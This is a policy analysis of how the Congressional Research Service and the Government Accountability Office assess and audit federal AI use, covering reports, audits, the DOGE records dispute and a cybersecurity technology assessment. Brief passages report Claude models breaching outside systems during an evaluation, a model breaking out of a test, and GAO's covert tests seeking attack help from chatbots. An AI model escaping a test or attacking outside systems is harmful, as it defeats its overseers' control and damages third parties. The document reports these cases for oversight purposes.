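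Choosing which options to list still takes judgment. Gallo devotes several pages to whether agencies should open FFRDC contracts to more competition, but the concluding section doesn't list that as an option or mention lifting the ban on new Pentagon centers. An aide who reads only the last page will see fewer options than the report supports.

Some critics think CRS has confused being nonpartisan with avoiding controversy. In 2007 a Wall Street Journal column claimed that CRS would no longer answer members' questions about the size and number of earmarks, the spending that members direct to particular projects. Aftergood (2007) reports in *Embattled CRS Director Speaks Out on Earmarks* that Daniel Mulhollan, then the director, replied that the column was full of mischaracterizations. If the column was right, the policy wasn't neutral, because refusing to answer would have helped the members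 with the most earmarks.

Two years later Mulhollan fired a division chief, Morris Davis, for criticizing military trials at Guantánamo in a newspaper article. FAS's *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* quotes the Library of Congress's lawyer, who argued that CRS staff had to use good judgment in outside writing because their sole mission was objective research. That is reasonable to ask of people who advise both parties, but it could put off AI researchers, many of whom are used to arguing about their field in public.

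### What CRS has published on AI

CRS keeps a list of its main AI publications, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which it updated on November 20. It contains 75 items, counting a video and its podcast version as one:

| Format | Items | What it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| In Focus | 27 | A brief of about two pages |
| Report | 19 | A longer study |
| Video | 13 | A recorded seminar or discussion |
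| Legal Sidebar | 8 | A short legal analysis |
| Insight | 7 | A short note, often on a recent event |
| Infographic | 1 | A guide to AI terms |

After the general overviews, defense and national security is the list's largest subject, with 12 items, followed by AI infrastructure with 10. The legal pieces cover questions such as who owns the copyright in AI-generated work and whether AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Other items introduce the technology. CRS's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, explains how a model that produces text or images differs from one that only classifies them.

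The main comparison of ways to regulate AI is CRS's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is most useful on the law. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but Congress had enacted fewer than 30 by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were provisions in spending or defense bills, and none gave an agency broad power to regulate AI. The report contrasts the European Union's single law, which sorts AI systems by risk, with China's separate rules for particular technologies. It does not cover computer chips, data centers or export controls.

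The report is weaker on whether the United States should regulate AI. Supporters say federal rules would reduce legal uncertainty and increase public trust. Opponents say the industry is already regulating itself and more rules would slow innovation. The summary and introduction repeat these claims without testing them, although an analyst could at least compare the companies' safety promises with what they have done.

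CRS is more precise about military AI. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) covers President Trump's order in February that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It distinguishes weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, weapons that a person can stop, and weapons that attack only what a person has selected. It suggests that Congress could put the Pentagon's policy into law, require more notifications, or restrict funding. It doesn't assess Anthropic's claim that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though a member of Congress choosing among these options would most need to know whether that claim is true.

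The April version of that note also appears to contain a mistake. It reports that a California judge blocked the government's action against Anthropic and that an appeals court in Washington then undid the ruling. But Anthropic had filed two lawsuits, because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the appeals court was handling the other lawsuit.

CRS's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated in October, discusses the two cases separately. The California judge permanently blocked one designation in August, and the appeals court upheld the other in September. An aide who read only the April note would have thought that spring that the government had defeated both challenges for now.

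The October brief also covers the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models on June 12 and lifted on June 30. It ends with questions for Congress, such as how hard it is for an agency to switch from one AI model to another. CRS writes that Congress could act or wait for the courts.

### How CRS treats severe risk

None of the 75 titles mentions loss of control, catastrophe or extinction. CRS covers severe risks mainly by writing about particular threats, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks by AI agents.

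In its 2025 report on regulation, CRS writes that "technical challenges" remain in making AI systems "align with human goals and values", and that researchers are working on them. That is accurate but doesn't tell a member of Congress what could happen if the researchers fail. The introduction mentions "existential or unacceptable risk" only in a quotation from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, which warned that governments might act too late.

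CRS's brief *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) explains Trump's Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. CRS gives "encoding alignment with human values" as its example of AI safety, and protection against "external threats such as cyberattacks" as its example of AI security. A model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company fits neither example exactly, because it is a security problem that comes from inside. The brief doesn't discuss loss of control, and the closest it comes is quoting a presidential memorandum that requires national security AI to be "steerable, and controllable".

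The omission is harder to excuse in the October brief on Anthropic. CRS discusses the limits of the company's models and cites British tests that found weaknesses in every system's safeguards, but leaves out the evaluation in which three Claude models breached outside systems.

CRS is used to setting out disputes it can't settle, so uncertainty about the risk doesn't explain the gap. An analyst could compare RAND's skepticism about AI takeover with its critics' arguments and list what Congress might do under each view. CRS may have done this in confidential memos, in which case the members who asked for them are better informed than the public reports suggest.

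### One executive order, two analyses

The order on AI and cybersecurity asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. CRS lists nine tasks the order gives to agencies, along with who is responsible for each and when it is due. It also finds several gaps. The order doesn't define the models it covers, developers can refuse to take part, and the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the new office that would collect information on AI-related threats.

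These are serious faults, but CRS introduces some of them by writing that Congress "might consider the extent to which certain implementation details" are missing. CRS could have said more plainly that the president had ordered a review without deciding what to review or how to pay for part of the work. In this case the cautious wording hides a conclusion, or at least makes it easy to miss.

The think tank CSIS is much more direct. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, it argues that the administration considered licensing the most powerful models, backed away, and is still reluctant to regulate a booming industry. It adds that this puts the administration at odds with most of the public shortly before midterm elections.

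A member of Congress will learn more from CSIS about why the order is weak, but CRS's list of deadlines and missing funds will probably be more useful for questioning Treasury officials about it. CRS would also struggle to keep the trust of members who support the president if it published a report under CSIS's title, and those members are best placed to get the order changed.

The dispute over Anthropic shows a similar contrast. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) urged Congress to help set the rules for military AI. ITIF published its own summary on February 26, the day before Trump's order. CRS published its first note on March 13 and left open whether Congress should act at all. ITIF's supporters include corporations, so readers have more reason to ask who benefits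 from its advice, but it gave that advice before the crisis broke.

### Slow updates and a small technical staff

Daniel Schuman, a former CRS employee who runs the American Governance Institute, is among those who want CRS to move faster. The institute's *Reimagining CRS In the AI Era* (2026) calls for CRS to be more agile and transparent and to provide more timely analysis and usable data.

CRS's record on AI is uneven. It took two weeks to publish its first note on the Anthropic dispute and five weeks to explain the executive order. It published versions of the longer Anthropic brief in May, July and October, but the main report on regulation still has its original date of June 4, 2025, which is before both events. The brief on the executive order came out a week after five of the order's nine tasks were due, and doesn't report whether agencies had completed them.

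Part of the problem may be that a few people do much of the work. Three analysts, Laurie Harris, Kelley Sayler and Ling Zhu, are named on at least 24 of the 75 items. The other authors include specialists in banking, health and campaign finance, whose expertise is more useful for explaining how AI affects those fields than for judging whether a safety test measured the right thing. In 2019, Fisher complained more broadly that CRS no longer had the capacity to do what the law required.

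CRS has also been trying to use AI to clear a backlog of bill summaries. It tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and AI developers. The Library of Congress separately asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform that would serve CRS and the Library's collections. The Library's acting head, Robert Newlen, warned lawmakers that without the platform "we will be left behind, as will Congress", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

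The 3% figure is weak evidence about what AI can do now. The test ran for two years, so its oldest models were well out of date by the end, and FedScoop doesn't name the models or report what share of human first drafts would have passed. CRS plans to test ChatGPT, Claude and three other tools in fiscal 2027.

The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" already use AI, after one of her amendment summaries went to a committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration, said that technology companies and think tanks were rushing to build their own tools for analyzing policy (*Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*). Donfried advised members to "go to CRS first". That is sensible when a mistake would have serious consequences, but staff will take easy questions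 to AI tools if CRS can't answer them nearly as fast.

### The fight over the Library of Congress

CRS serves Congress, but it is part of the Library of Congress, whose head the president appoints with the Senate's approval. On May 8, 2025, Trump fired the librarian, Carla Hayden. Four days later the White House named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general and Trump's former lawyer, as acting librarian. Roll Call (2025) reported that Newlen, who had stepped in after the firing, told staff the Library had "not yet received direction from Congress." Schuman said it was unconstitutional to appoint an executive official to run a legislative agency.

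The most immediate danger was to confidentiality. According to The Week's *Is Trump trying to take over Congress?*, CRS holds a database of the questions members have asked over the past 50 years. A president who could search it might learn which members were planning an investigation and what legal weaknesses they had found. Members who feared this might stop asking CRS questions. House Democrats raised the Library's confidential communications with its inspector general, The Spokesman-Review reports. The Project On Government Oversight warned in *A Power Grab at the Library of Congress* that the firing threatened CRS's nonpartisan support.

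Blanche doesn't seem to have taken control. Newlen was still acting librarian a year later, when he asked the Senate for the Library's next budget (Newlen, *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). In June 2026 the House passed a bill to take over the power to appoint the librarian (Roll Call, *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power*, 2026). Its sponsor, Morgan Griffith, is a Republican, so the president's opponents aren't the only ones who want to keep the Library under Congress.

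CRS has kept publishing material the administration probably dislikes. It pointed out the gaps in Trump's executive order and reported a judge's finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights. This offers some reassurance about the public reports, but it doesn't show whether members of Congress have become more careful about what they ask CRS in private.

### Do lawmakers use the reports?

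The 75,000 requests show that Congress wants CRS's help, but they don't show whether that help changes laws. Many requests have little to do with legislation. Donfried told the House committee that one of CRS's most popular reports is a guide to whom congressional offices can contact when helping constituents.

There is little evidence of how Congress has used CRS's research on AI in particular. A House committee's *AI Flash Reports* note that CRS has written about AI regulation and oversight but give no example of a member who used the research. Trade publications also report on CRS's work. MeriTalk, for instance, covered the options for Congress in the July version of the Anthropic brief. Such coverage brings the analysis to more readers but doesn't show that it changed a bill.

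Confidentiality makes CRS's influence especially hard to trace. If an analyst's memo persuaded a senator to drop a badly drafted definition of AI, both the memo and the abandoned wording might stay private. CRS could at least publish how many AI requests it gets each year and on what subjects. This would show whether members are asking about loss of control, but not which members asked.

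## GAO's AI accountability framework and its audits of federal agencies

GAO's auditors judge whether an agency has met a standard and recommend changes, both of which CRS analysts avoid. They compare evidence with a criterion, a statement of what should be happening. If a law gives an agency 30 days to pay its bills and its records show that it takes 45, the auditor has a finding. The auditor then works out why the payments are late and what harm this does, and recommends a fix.

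Auditors lacked specific criteria for judging AI. They couldn't tell from a policy that AI should be "reliable" which records to ask for or what would count as failing. Reading a model's code also reveals little, and a model's accuracy can decline after launch even if no one changes it. In 2021 GAO published an accountability framework, a set of practices that agencies could follow and auditors could check. GAO developed it with advice from experts in government, industry and nonprofits (Martin, 2021, *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability*).

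### Four principles and a DHS privacy tool

The framework groups its practices under four principles. The questions in the last column are examples of what an auditor might ask.

| Principle | What the agency should do | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set goals, assign responsibility, hire people with the right skills and manage risks | Who has the authority to switch the system off? |
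| Data | Record where the data came from and check that they are reliable and representative | Do the training data include the kinds of cases the system will meet? |
| Performance | Choose measures of success, test the parts and the whole, and look for bias | How often is the system wrong, and about whom? |
| Monitoring | Keep checking after launch, and decide whether the system is still worth using | Is it as accurate as it was a year ago? |

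GAO explained in testimony about AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that the practices cover a system from design and development through deployment and continuous monitoring. An agency that had written one of MITRE's assurance plans would already have much of the evidence an auditor wants.

GAO used 11 of the framework's practices to audit a DHS cybersecurity tool that detects personal information. OrangeSlices AI, a trade site, summarized the audit in *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. DHS had fully carried out four practices and partly carried out five, all in governance, performance and monitoring. It had not carried out the two data practices, which were documenting where the data used to develop the tool came from and checking whether they were reliable. GAO made eight recommendations.

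The missing data work makes the tool's test scores and monitoring less reliable. If the developers had trained and tested the tool only on American records, it might score well and still miss foreign phone numbers or unfamiliar spellings of names. DHS could fail to notice this even with careful monitoring after launch, because monitoring catches a decline in performance more easily than a flaw that was there from the start.

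This kind of audit checks whether DHS did the work that would expose a bad tool, but it doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. An agency could in principle pass with a mediocre system and good paperwork, or fail because nobody had documented a good system.

### Counting what agencies use

Auditors need to know which AI systems an agency uses before they can check them. A 2020 executive order required agencies to list their unclassified, nonsensitive uses of AI, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. Each entry is an AI use case, meaning one specific application, such as a tool that sorts incoming mail.

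In its first major review of these inventories, in December 2023, GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned AI use cases, while the other three reported none. Agencies had not met all the legal requirements for managing AI, and government-wide guidance on how they should acquire and use it still did not exist. GAO made 35 recommendations.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on using AI in March 2024 and on buying it that September. GAO deserves little credit for this guidance, because President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had already started the work. OMB replaced both documents in April 2025, after President Trump took office. The new rules still require inventories, and they also require an impact assessment before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI, such as a system that affects people's access to benefits. An agency's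 chief AI officer can waive specific requirements but must report each waiver to OMB and, where the law allows, publish a summary. These requirements are much better audit criteria than "reliable", because an auditor can ask to see the assessment.

*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (July 2025), GAO's next count, reports that AI use cases at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

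| | 2023 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 32 | 282 | 781% |
| Other AI | 539 | 828 | 54% |
| Total | 571 | 1,110 | 94% |

Generative AI therefore accounts for a little under half of the growth. About 61% of the generative uses were for internal work such as improving writing, finding information and tracking programs. The more ambitious examples included automating parts of medical imaging at VA and searching publications for polio outbreaks in areas thought to be free of the disease.

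Of the 282 generative AI use cases, 159 were ideas or projects still in development. The Energy Department and NASA reported fewer use cases than the year before, which their officials attributed to a clearer definition of research and development in the reporting rules. The 2023 review covered more agencies, so its 1,200 use cases can't be compared directly with later counts. The 2025 count excludes the Pentagon, which is exempt from the public inventory.

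The number of use cases is also a poor measure of risk, because a chatbot that helps one office rewrite its emails counts the same as a system that affects thousands of benefit claims. GAO checked the inventories for duplicate and missing entries and judged them reliable enough for a general overview, but they cannot support much more than that.

Officials at 10 of 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policy, such as that on data privacy, could be an obstacle to using generative AI. Officials at four said the technology was changing so quickly that it was hard to write policies for it. These are the agencies' own explanations, and an agency that wants fewer rules has a reason to blame the existing ones.

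### Buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, so a poorly written contract can leave them unable to test a system or use its data. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases: four each at the Pentagon and DHS, three at VA, and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025.

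Some agencies had sought AI to solve a particular problem. In other cases, a company offered AI to an agency that had no stated requirement for it. Such an offer can introduce the agency to a useful product it didn't know about, but without a stated requirement, the agency has no obvious way to test whether the product works.

The main finding shows how an audit fits together:

- **Criterion:** OMB said agencies should share what they learn from buying AI, through an online repository that GSA developed.
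- **Evidence:** None of the four agencies was systematically collecting those lessons.
- **Cause:** Their own policies didn't require it.
- **Effect:** They could repeat one another's mistakes, or miss good contract terms on data rights and testing.
- **Recommendation:** Each agency should change its policy to require collection.

GSA was one of the four, so the agency that built the repository was not prepared to contribute to it.

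GAO cautions that the 13 purchases in its sample can't represent the whole government, though it picked them to cover different technologies, contract types and stages. The sample's age is a larger weakness, because the last contract predates both OMB's current rules and the AI models that agencies can buy now.

The auditors also could not rely on the public inventories alone. One agency's leaders told them about a recent purchase that was missing from the public list, and for the Pentagon they had to use a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

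### Oversight of AI in the Pentagon

Audits of the Pentagon are more valuable because it is exempt from the public inventory. In GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, published on October 14, 2026, officials put the number of AI use cases at 378 as of February but thought the true total was probably higher.

GAO judged the Pentagon largely against the department's own commitments. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and published a plan in 2022 with 64 tasks to implement them. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny, 29 of those tasks were incomplete by April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its purpose or how often it should meet. Officials at four parts of the department told GAO they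 had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with.

Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible for the program had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. The positions had existed since 2023 and included one for an AI ethicist. Even a full staff of 10 would be small for 378 use cases, but the military services and defense agencies were meant to do most of the work, with the central office supplying guidance and tools.

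GAO therefore surveyed 10 of those components about one AI use case each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives some of the results:

- Four said that no requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI principles.
- Four had not identified operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

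The third answer is the most worrying, since an office that plans to monitor a system would normally know it. But ten cases are too few to show how common any of this is. The survey closed in August 2025, 14 months before GAO published the results, and the Pentagon changed its approach in that time.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and put speed ahead of most other goals. Under the strategy, responsible AI should use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses, which was the issue in the dispute with Anthropic. This creates a problem for auditors who judge an agency against its own policy, because the agency's performance can appear to improve if it weakens the policy. GAO's framework is useful here because the Pentagon can't rewrite it.

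### What became of the recommendations

GAO can't order an agency to do anything. It publishes each recommendation, asks the agency whether it agrees, and tracks what happens on its website until it considers the matter closed. The record on AI and related data security is mixed:

| What GAO recommended | To whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly check whether the AI strategy needs updating | Pentagon | Carried out by March 2024 |
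| Set a timeline for defining the AI workforce | Pentagon | Partly accepted, still open in May 2026 |
| Require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases | Pentagon, DHS, GSA and VA | All four accepted in April 2026 |
| Give the responsible AI council a charter, and address staffing needs | Pentagon | Both accepted, both open in October 2026 |
| Fix six weaknesses in how DOGE staff could use payment systems | Treasury | Three accepted, no position on the other three, none carried out by September 2026 |

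The recommendation on the AI strategy was the easiest to carry out because it needed only a document, and GAO closed it after the Pentagon published guidance that included a yearly review. Defining the AI workforce takes people and money. The Pentagon told GAO in 2024 that it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more funding to finish, and it provided no further information over the following year.

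An agency can easily accept a recommendation without carrying it out, so counting acceptances would overstate GAO's influence. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's October recommendations by email, including the one about staffing, although its officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

GAO relies mostly on Congress to put pressure on agencies. A committee can question an agency's leaders about an open recommendation, write it into law or make it a condition of the agency's funding. In October, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out earlier AI recommendations that the Pentagon had left open. Publicity also helps, especially when a finding is as easy to repeat as "three of 10 jobs". But a committee has to be interested enough to act, and the members who asked for an audit may have lost their majority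 by the time GAO finishes it.

### When agencies refuse to answer

GAO has a legal right to see agencies' records, which sets it apart from think tanks. The hardest recent test of that right was its audit of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, which got wide access to federal data systems in 2025. The audit called for the same kinds of records that auditors need to find out what an AI system can read or change, though it was not an AI audit.

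GAO published *DOGE* (2026) in September after its auditors spent 18 months asking six agencies which systems their DOGE teams could use and whether the teams followed security rules.

| Agency | Told GAO which systems | Gave evidence on security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partly | Partly |
| Department of Education | Partly | Partly |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partly | Partly |
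| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partly | No |
| Small Business Administration | No | No |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No | No |

The first four reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held personal information and managed contracts, grants and finances. GAO couldn't tell whether team members could alter the data. Some of the evidence it got was incomplete. The Education Department, for instance, supplied signed copies of its rules for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth.

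*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes several reasons the agencies gave. Three cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau also complained that GAO was imposing an undue burden. NOAA's top lawyer argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit requested by a committee's ranking member, the minority party's leader on the committee.

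GAO replied that none of these reasons reduced its right to the records. It also said that it had routinely obtained this kind of information from these and other agencies and kept it confidential. That history makes the claims about sensitive information less convincing. A pending lawsuit is a better reason for caution, but it hardly explains why two agencies didn't respond at all.

NOAA's argument could do the most damage. If it held, the minority party could get an AI program audited only if the majority agreed, a law required it, or GAO's head chose to start the work. The objection will matter less in practice if Democrats take control of committees in January as expected, since many who asked for the DOGE audit would no longer be in the minority.

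GAO still has some access despite the refusals. While VA was ignoring its questions about DOGE, GAO was reviewing three of the department's AI purchases, and VA accepted the recommendation from that audit. Access seems to depend more on the subject than on the agency. GAO can probably still find out how VA buys a scheduling tool, but might struggle to learn about an AI system that the White House wanted to protect. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* that agencies also withheld information from a separate GAO review that August.

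When auditors get records, their findings don't always embarrass the administration. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that between April and July 2025 DOGE staff had entered any of the personnel systems they asked to use. At the Treasury, however, it found that a DOGE team member had failed to secure information properly because controls were incomplete. If an agency has done nothing wrong, refusing to cooperate prevents GAO from confirming that.

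GAO can sue for records, but that power gives it limited leverage. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its best-known attempt, a suit for records from Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. A new suit could take years, and a loss could leave GAO with less power than it has now.

### The fight over GAO's budget and leadership

GAO has also had to defend its own funding. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill to cut its budget by 25%. The Senate's draft, released in November, would raise it by nearly 6% to $860 million, according to *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026). The House cut would leave GAO with roughly $610 million, based on those figures. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, and Congress may extend it.

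The dispute is mainly about GAO's rulings that the administration broke budget law by withholding money Congress had approved. The House bill would also stop GAO from suing over such cases without specific permission from Congress. AI audits have little to do with the dispute, but the same budget pays for them. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) describes a plan for 2027 to 2032 that would be hard to carry out with a quarter less money.

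The choice of a new comptroller general, who runs GAO, may affect the agency for longer than one year's budget, because comptrollers general serve for 15 years and the president can't fire them. Gene Dodaro retired from the post in 2025. On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director at OMB, as the permanent successor.

By law, a bipartisan commission should first recommend at least three candidates (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said Republicans had skipped the commission's deliberations. A few Republicans also had doubts, Krawzak reported (2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). A spokesman for Senator John Curtis said the senator was concerned that the nomination was too partisan for such a long and independent appointment.

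Ueland spent years as a senior Senate aide and knows how Congress works, which counts in his favor. A 15-year term could also loosen old loyalties, since it would outlast this administration by more than a decade. But OMB wrote the rules on AI that GAO uses as criteria, and OMB's director, Russell Vought, has called GAO "hyper partisan" and disputes its authority over the executive branch. A new comptroller general could weaken AI oversight without suppressing a finding, by starting fewer audits or giving up more quickly when an agency refused to hand over records.

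The Senate had not decided on Ueland's nomination by the start of December. A committee advanced it, but Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, kept it out of a vote on a large group of nominees, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*. Ueland would therefore need a separate vote.

### What the framework covers poorly

The framework predates ChatGPT and suits a system that an agency builds or commissions for one job. An agency that buys a general-purpose model usually can't say where the training data came from, because the company keeps that secret. In the Pentagon survey, an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This situation is normal, since companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford research that GAO cites.

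Agencies can partly make up for missing records about a model's training data by testing the model on their own cases and requiring more information in the contract. Testing is a weaker check when nobody knows what the model was trained on, as with the DHS tool. Still, refusing every model with undisclosed data would be impractical. GAO could help by saying how much extra testing should make up for missing records.

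The framework's practices on responsibility, testing and monitoring still apply to AI agents, but an auditor would also want to know which passwords an agent holds, what it can do without approval, and whether someone can stop it halfway through a task. The inventory also becomes less informative, because an agency could list an agent as one use case while its staff used it for 50 kinds of work.

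The framework also does little to address harms outside the government. It covers whether a system serves an agency's goals, so an agency could follow every practice while using a chatbot that would help a stranger plan an attack. GAO can audit whether a regulator is doing its job but has no general power to inspect an AI company. GAO's technology assessments and chatbot tests cover some of these risks.

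### GAO's own use of AI

In August 2026 GAO promised to hold itself to the standards it applies to others. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) requires staff to review AI-generated material before using it in an audit, tie it to verifiable sources, and disclose it. GAO also keeps a public inventory of its AI use cases.

The strategy includes a self-assessment in five areas, with three possible ratings. GAO rated itself "developing", the middle rating, for governance, choice of uses, workforce and monitoring, and "foundational", the lowest, for data and infrastructure. It had not yet created a system for recording where the data behind its AI tools came from, and had no process for tracking what those tools cost and achieved.

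This candor makes GAO more believable as an auditor. Its weak spot is missing records about data, which was also the worst failing at DHS, so GAO is asking agencies to do something it hasn't finished doing itself. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but it gives agencies an excuse to put off the work. GAO plans to set measures of its own progress before it updates the strategy in 2027, and publishing the results would be the best way to counter that excuse.

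## Technology assessment and covert testing of AI at GAO

GAO's work on AI includes technology assessments for legislators as well as checks on whether agencies followed the rules. In spring 2026, it also ran covert tests on four popular chatbots, asking each for help with an attack without telling the companies behind the chatbots.

Suppose agencies are buying AI tools that detect network break-ins. An auditor would check whether an agency had tested its tool as the rules require. A forecaster would estimate how many break-ins the tools will prevent by 2028, and anyone could score the estimate later. An advocate would argue for a position, such as a ban on tools that act without human approval. A technology assessor would explain what the tools catch and miss, then set out options for Congress, agencies and companies, with the benefits and drawbacks of each.

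GAO's audits and assessments can start in much the same way. For an audit published in March 2026, GAO convened a panel of experts, as it often does for assessments, to identify the privacy risks of AI. But the audit's title includes the words "OMB Action Needed", which identify the agency that was supposed to respond. Assessments usually don't make a particular agency responsible for a policy option, and GAO doesn't follow up on these options the way it does on recommendations.

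### The office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members wanted technical advice that didn't come from the executive branch. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work. OTA published more than 700 studies before a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, ended its funding in 1995.

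Closing OTA saved only about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its studies often arrived too late for the debates they were meant to inform, and that other organizations could do the work. Some Republicans also thought the office leaned left, partly because of its skeptical studies of President Reagan's missile defense program.

GAO began doing technology assessments as a pilot in 2002. In 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which brought more scientists and engineers into an agency known for its auditors.

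Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The best argument for doing so is that OTA's board would give members of both parties a stake in the studies and, under the 1972 law, could subpoena documents by majority vote. GAO has no general power to demand records from an AI company. A revived OTA would also stay out of the dispute over withheld spending that threatens GAO's budget.

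On the other hand, a small separate office is easy to abolish, as OTA was. It would have to compete with AI companies for staff and would repeat some of GAO's work. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, so the board's subpoena power would add less than it seems. In a 2019 review for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small office for a science adviser instead of bringing OTA back. That still looks like the better plan, unless the House's proposed cut to GAO's budget is enacted.

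### How GAO carries out an assessment

Assessments, like audits, usually begin with a request. For example, in a March letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), August Pfluger, the chairman of its counterterrorism subcommittee, asked GAO to examine how AI has changed what violent extremists can do, how it has changed the work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies work with technology companies. The letter leaves the method to GAO, which could respond with an audit, an assessment or something else.

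GAO's staff then turn the request into research questions. They read the technical literature and agency documents, and interview officials, academics and companies. They usually also hold a meeting of experts, where people who disagree have to answer one another. This is a quick way to learn about a field that changes every few months, but the findings depend on who is invited. A panel with many AI vendors, for example, might talk more about obstacles to adopting AI tools than about reasons not to adopt them.

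GAO then describes the policy options, giving the likely benefits ("opportunities") and drawbacks ("considerations") of each without saying which it prefers. It normally sends the draft to agencies and outside experts for comment before publishing. Reviewers can catch technical mistakes, but they can't do much about a list of options that is too long or too vague to use.

### The assessment of AI and cybersecurity

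In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on November 20, GAO found that AI has mostly increased the speed, scale and precision of familiar kinds of cyberattack. For instance, AI has made convincing phishing messages and deepfakes easier to produce. Attackers have also begun to use AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

GAO gives two examples from 2026. In February an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount what GAO calls a widespread attack. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices that had weak passwords and didn't require a second form of identification. In June investigators found that an attacker had built a laboratory in which AI agents looked for new techniques in security research and tested malicious code against security products.

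The February attack is evidence that AI helps weak attackers reach more victims, but ordinary precautions would probably have stopped it. The June case is more worrying because those agents were working on ways to get past the precautions. Both examples come from industry reporting, and the companies that investigate attacks often sell protection against them. A legislator cannot tell from either example how many more attacks succeed because of AI.

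Cyber defenders have used other kinds of AI for decades. Generative AI can now help them find flaws in source code and sort through large amounts of network data. But GAO's experts identified many obstacles, including cost, a shortage of skills, poor data, fragmented regulation and too little information sharing. The AI tools can also create new vulnerabilities. There are no widely accepted criteria for measuring how good generative AI is at attack or defense, so an agency choosing between two products may have little evidence besides the sellers' claims.

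GAO's summary doesn't state whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, offered a forecast in a 2026 publication. They expect AI to raise the risks in the near term, but think the advantage could shift to defenders in the long run, given investment and coordination. That is a large condition, but the forecast gives Congress a better reason to spend money now than a list of gains on both sides does.

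GAO offers 16 policy options under four goals:

| Goal | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps in guidance and practice | 4 | Harmonize security requirements; share more information about threats |
| Fill gaps in research | 3 | Expand places to test AI; study how to identify and manage AI agents |
| Govern AI tools throughout their life | 7 | Require a person to approve consequential actions; check a tool's output before and during use |
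| Strengthen the workforce | 2 | Keep up existing security skills; train more people in AI |

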